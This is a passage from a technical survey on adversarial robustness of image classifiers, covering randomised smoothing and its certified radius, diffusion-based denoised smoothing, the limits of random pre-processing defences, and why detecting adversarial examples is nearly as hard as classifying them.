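Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't add their benefits. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure improved adversarially trained classifiers, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with direct gradients. Purification at $t^*$ = 0.1 lowered one robust network's accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and more noise lowered it further. Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 leading robust ImageNet networks, and accuracy fell for all of them.

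Generative models have helped more during training than in purification. Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network, shown in the last table, and Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger one both learned partly from images that a generative model had produced. Adversarial training used these extra examples to change the classifiers' features.

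## Guarantees from adding noise to the input

A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image once, removes it and passes the result to the classifier. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and uses the count for each predicted class to prove that the final prediction is robust. The proof requires no knowledge of the classifier's features, so smoothing is the strongest case for defending a classifier at the input alone.

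### A vote among noisy copies

Let $f$ be any classifier. Its smoothed version is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

To evaluate it, we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the image, classify the noisy copy, and repeat. The answer is the class predicted most often. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so $\sigma$ = 0.5 is very heavy noise, about 128 on the 0 to 255 scale.

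Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this procedure, under the name PixelDP. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

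can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma$ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a typical length of about 28, more than forty times the radius.

### Why the vote changes slowly

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud centred on it, and a perturbation $\delta$ moves that centre. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the classifier receives nearly the same noisy images. An attacker can change the vote only if wrong answers are common in the new cloud but rare in the old one.

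Cohen and colleagues worked out the arrangement of wrong answers that helps the attacker most. With two classes, it is a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The top class's share then falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and for any other classifier with the same $p_A$ it stays at least this high. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers a 90% share to 75% at worst, and it takes a length of 0.64 to bring it down to 50%.

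$\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any classifier, even one full of near-discontinuities. A thin region of wrong answers next to the image contains few of the noisy copies, so it barely affects the vote. This bound comes from the averaging, whereas Lipschitz-bounded networks get a similar one by constraining their layers.

Smoothing doesn't help with every kind of fragility. Cohen and colleagues show that it leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear score would therefore stay fragile. A classifier can have a large certified radius only if it keeps giving the right answer under heavy noise, so it can't depend on faint patterns.

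In the earlier example with two numbers, the most accurate classifier multiplied the faint number by 40, and an attack of length 0.2 cut its accuracy to 9%. If we add noise with $\sigma$ = 0.5 to both numbers, the best classifier for the noisy inputs multiplies the faint one by only about 0.5. This classifier is right 85% of the time on clean inputs and 80% of the time under the same attack. Adding noise removed the reliance on the faint number without anyone having to identify it, but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 points.

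### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On 2019 hardware, certifying took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph.

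Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time. An attacker can make the system decline by perturbing an image so that the vote is nearly tied, even if the perturbation is within the certified radius.

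The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on that label's share is about 99.993%, which corresponds to a radius of 3.8$\sigma$. Certifying 5$\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies, even if they all got the same label.

### Using a ready-made denoiser

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. Ordinary classifiers rarely recognise noisy photographs, so they do badly under smoothing. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 certified only 4% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

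Putting a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier raised this to 33%. The theorem holds for any function, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as $f$. This denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and whose distribution is known, whereas the denoisers in earlier trials had to remove the attacker's perturbation. A poor denoiser makes the certified radius smaller but doesn't invalidate it.

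On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got higher accuracy by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's labels than by training it to minimise pixel error. Liao and colleagues had found much the same for their guided denoiser. If the classifier's weights are secret, other classifiers can be used in its place during this training. Salman and colleagues used this approach to protect four commercial image-recognition services.

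Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did without the special training. They combined a public diffusion model with BEiT, a public ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. For each noise level $\sigma$, they find the diffusion step whose signal share $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, and have the diffusion model estimate the clean picture in a single step. BEiT then classifies the estimate. DiffPure uses the same ingredients but offers no such guarantee.

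The table gives each method's certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of photographs it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the length shown. An attacker limited to a perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Method | Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
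| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Best for each radius | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier method | Best for each radius | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

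More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones. The diffusion model helps most at small radii. At radii of 1.5 and above, classifiers trained specially for smoothing did slightly better, and at 3.0 they did much better.

The same pattern holds on CIFAR-10. With a ready-made classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 76.7% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 32.1% at 1.0, compared with previous bests of 74.9% and 39.8%. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised their figures to 79.3% and 35.5%.

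Part of the improvement comes from better classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier had been pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. When Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. Fine-tuning that network on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%. So the guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's features, but the number of images it covers depends on them.

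*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch between denoised images and the clean images a classifier has learned from. On MNIST, with $\sigma$ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, it reports 69.0% for plain smoothing, 90.2% for a pretrained version of Carlini and colleagues' method, and 96.9% for SmoothMix, which trains the classifier for smoothing. *DiffSmooth* (2023) instead adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model, and reports higher certified robustness than eight other methods.

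At high noise levels, the diffusion model itself introduces errors. If it runs all its usual steps, it produces sharp pictures with invented details, and sometimes a different object. A single step gives a blurry picture that is usually more faithful. Carlini and colleagues attribute the multi-step errors to the fresh noise that the model adds at each step, which destroys information about the original. In support of this explanation, a sampler that takes 18 steps without fresh noise raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at $\sigma$ = 1.0. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise finds that additional random steps lower clean accuracy on ImageNet.

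### Per-pixel budgets

The radius is a Euclidean length, but most of the trials in earlier sections limited how much each input number could change. An attacker who can change each of $d$ numbers by $\epsilon$ can make a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a Euclidean radius $R$ guarantees a max-norm radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$.

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Carlini and colleagues certified 35.5% of images at a radius of 1.0, which therefore covers changes of up to 4.6/255 per number. For ImageNet, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so even a radius of 3.0, at which they certified 13.1% of images, covers slightly less than 2/255. The usual budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1.

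A different kind of noise would hardly help. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any noise distribution that guarantees a given max-norm radius for all base classifiers must have variance that grows in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the pixels. The distribution has to overlap with its shifted copy for every permitted perturbation, since otherwise some classifier could tell the two apart and vote differently on them. Permitted perturbations can be as long as $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in many perpendicular directions, so the noise has to be wide in all of those directions. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost optimal. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise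 drawn independently for each pixel.

These proofs concern guarantees that hold for every possible classifier. A method that used an additional fact about the classifier could get around them, but it would no longer act on the input alone.

The effect of dimension is milder if the extra pixels are redundant. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise. Suppose a classifier needs only the coarse content of a 224 × 224 picture, and can get it by averaging blocks of 16 pixels to make a 56 × 56 picture. Averaging cuts the noise to a quarter, so the classifier can tolerate four times as much noise as it could if given the small picture directly, and its Euclidean radius is four times as large. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times as large, the max-norm radius stays the same. Real classifiers also use fine detail, which heavy noise destroys.

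The guarantee does not cover changes that are large in the Euclidean norm, even if a person would consider them harmless. Xu and colleagues' richer colours and the slight sideways shifts used against DiffPure can both easily exceed the radius.

### Random filters without a guarantee

Smoothing works by randomising the input, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that other random filters don't work, for two reasons.

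First, many of these filters are not random enough to hinder even a standard attack. Gao and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Fifty steps of PGD, each using a single random rotation, fooled the classifier every time, as did ten steps that each averaged over five rotations. When they repeated the attack on Guo and colleagues' random cropping without averaging over crops, it still succeeded 99% of the time, with a thirtieth of the gradient computations.

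The second reason applies to filters with a lot of randomness. Designers retrain the classifier on filtered images to restore its accuracy, but the less the filter affects the retrained classifier's output, the more the defended system behaves like the original one, including under attack.

An example in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* makes this precise. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class. The attacker can move the input by up to 1. The filter adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

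| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Filter, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Filter, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Filter, adjusted classifier, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The filter adds no robustness at this budget. Multiplying the two columns gives 50% in every row, so the same share of all inputs survives the attack each time. The second column rises only because the filter makes the classifier fail on more inputs before the attack begins, and this rise disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy.

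Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. Attacks on BaRT, which applies several random transformations in a random order, succeeded nearly every time once the network had been fine-tuned on transformed images. They also tested Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, using an attack that tries to force a specific wrong label with a budget of 8/255.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy, before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
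|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.0 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made the attack more successful at every noise level, as predicted. But the attack still failed most of the time at the three higher noise levels, and it failed more often as the noise increased. The network evidently kept some robustness even after it had adapted to the noise. The exact figures are less certain, because the attack ran for only 100 steps and had to force a particular label, which is harder than causing any error.

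Gaussian noise changes an image in every direction of the input space, including the attacker's, while a classifier can be unaffected by rotation and still be fooled by small pixel changes. Only a classifier that gives the same answer almost everywhere can ignore Gaussian noise completely, so if a classifier's answer is stable around an image, wrong answers must be rare there in all directions. Training a classifier to cope with noise therefore increases its vote share and certified radius, while training it to cope with an ordinary random filter only removes the difficulty the filter caused the attacker.

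The certificate also holds against an attacker who knows everything except the random draws, so it doesn't depend on confusing the attack. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of their work for a wider audience, Gao and colleagues called smoothing the only exception to their negative verdict on stochastic pre-processing defences against fully informed attackers. They did not exempt DiffPure and warned that stronger attacks might break it. Lee and Kim's tests a year later largely supported that warning.

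### Rejecting attacked inputs

A system that can't classify an attacked image correctly might still detect the attack and refuse to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection is closer in difficulty to correct classification than many researchers have assumed.

He counts a detector as robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every perturbed version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects it. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

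1. Run the detector on the input, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ for a point that it accepts, and use the label of that point.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in the second step always finds a point, because $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. The detector is robust at that distance, so a point it accepts must have the right label.

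The second step is impractical because it searches a huge space around the input, so Tramèr uses the construction to check whether claims about detectors are plausible, not as a usable defence. The classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and he argues that data, not computing time, mostly limits robust classifiers. A detector with spectacular results would then imply a breakthrough in robust classification that its designers never claimed.

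He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best existing classifier had 30% at that distance. An MNIST detector was supposed to withstand changes of length 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Most of these evaluations used no adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke several of the detectors completely.

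Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument, which is that nobody has ruled out that unlimited computing time at the moment of classification would make robust classification much easier. If it did, a good detector could exist without implying anything surprising. But the results for defences with proofs fit his theorem closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a separately designed detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

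Detection has the advantage of covering twice the distance. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$, and smoothing can provide such a classifier. Suppose a defender uses Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system with $\sigma$ = 0.25 and rejects every input whose certified radius is below 0.5. If an attacker moves a certified image by less than 1.0 and the system accepts the result, the midpoint lies within both certified radii, so both images must have the same label. The system would then withstand attacks of length up to 1.0 on 71.1% of photographs, compared with 54.3% when certifying that distance without rejection. But it would also reject some clean photographs that it could have classified correctly, lowering clean accuracy from 82.8% to 71.1%, and it would need thousands of noisy copies of every input.
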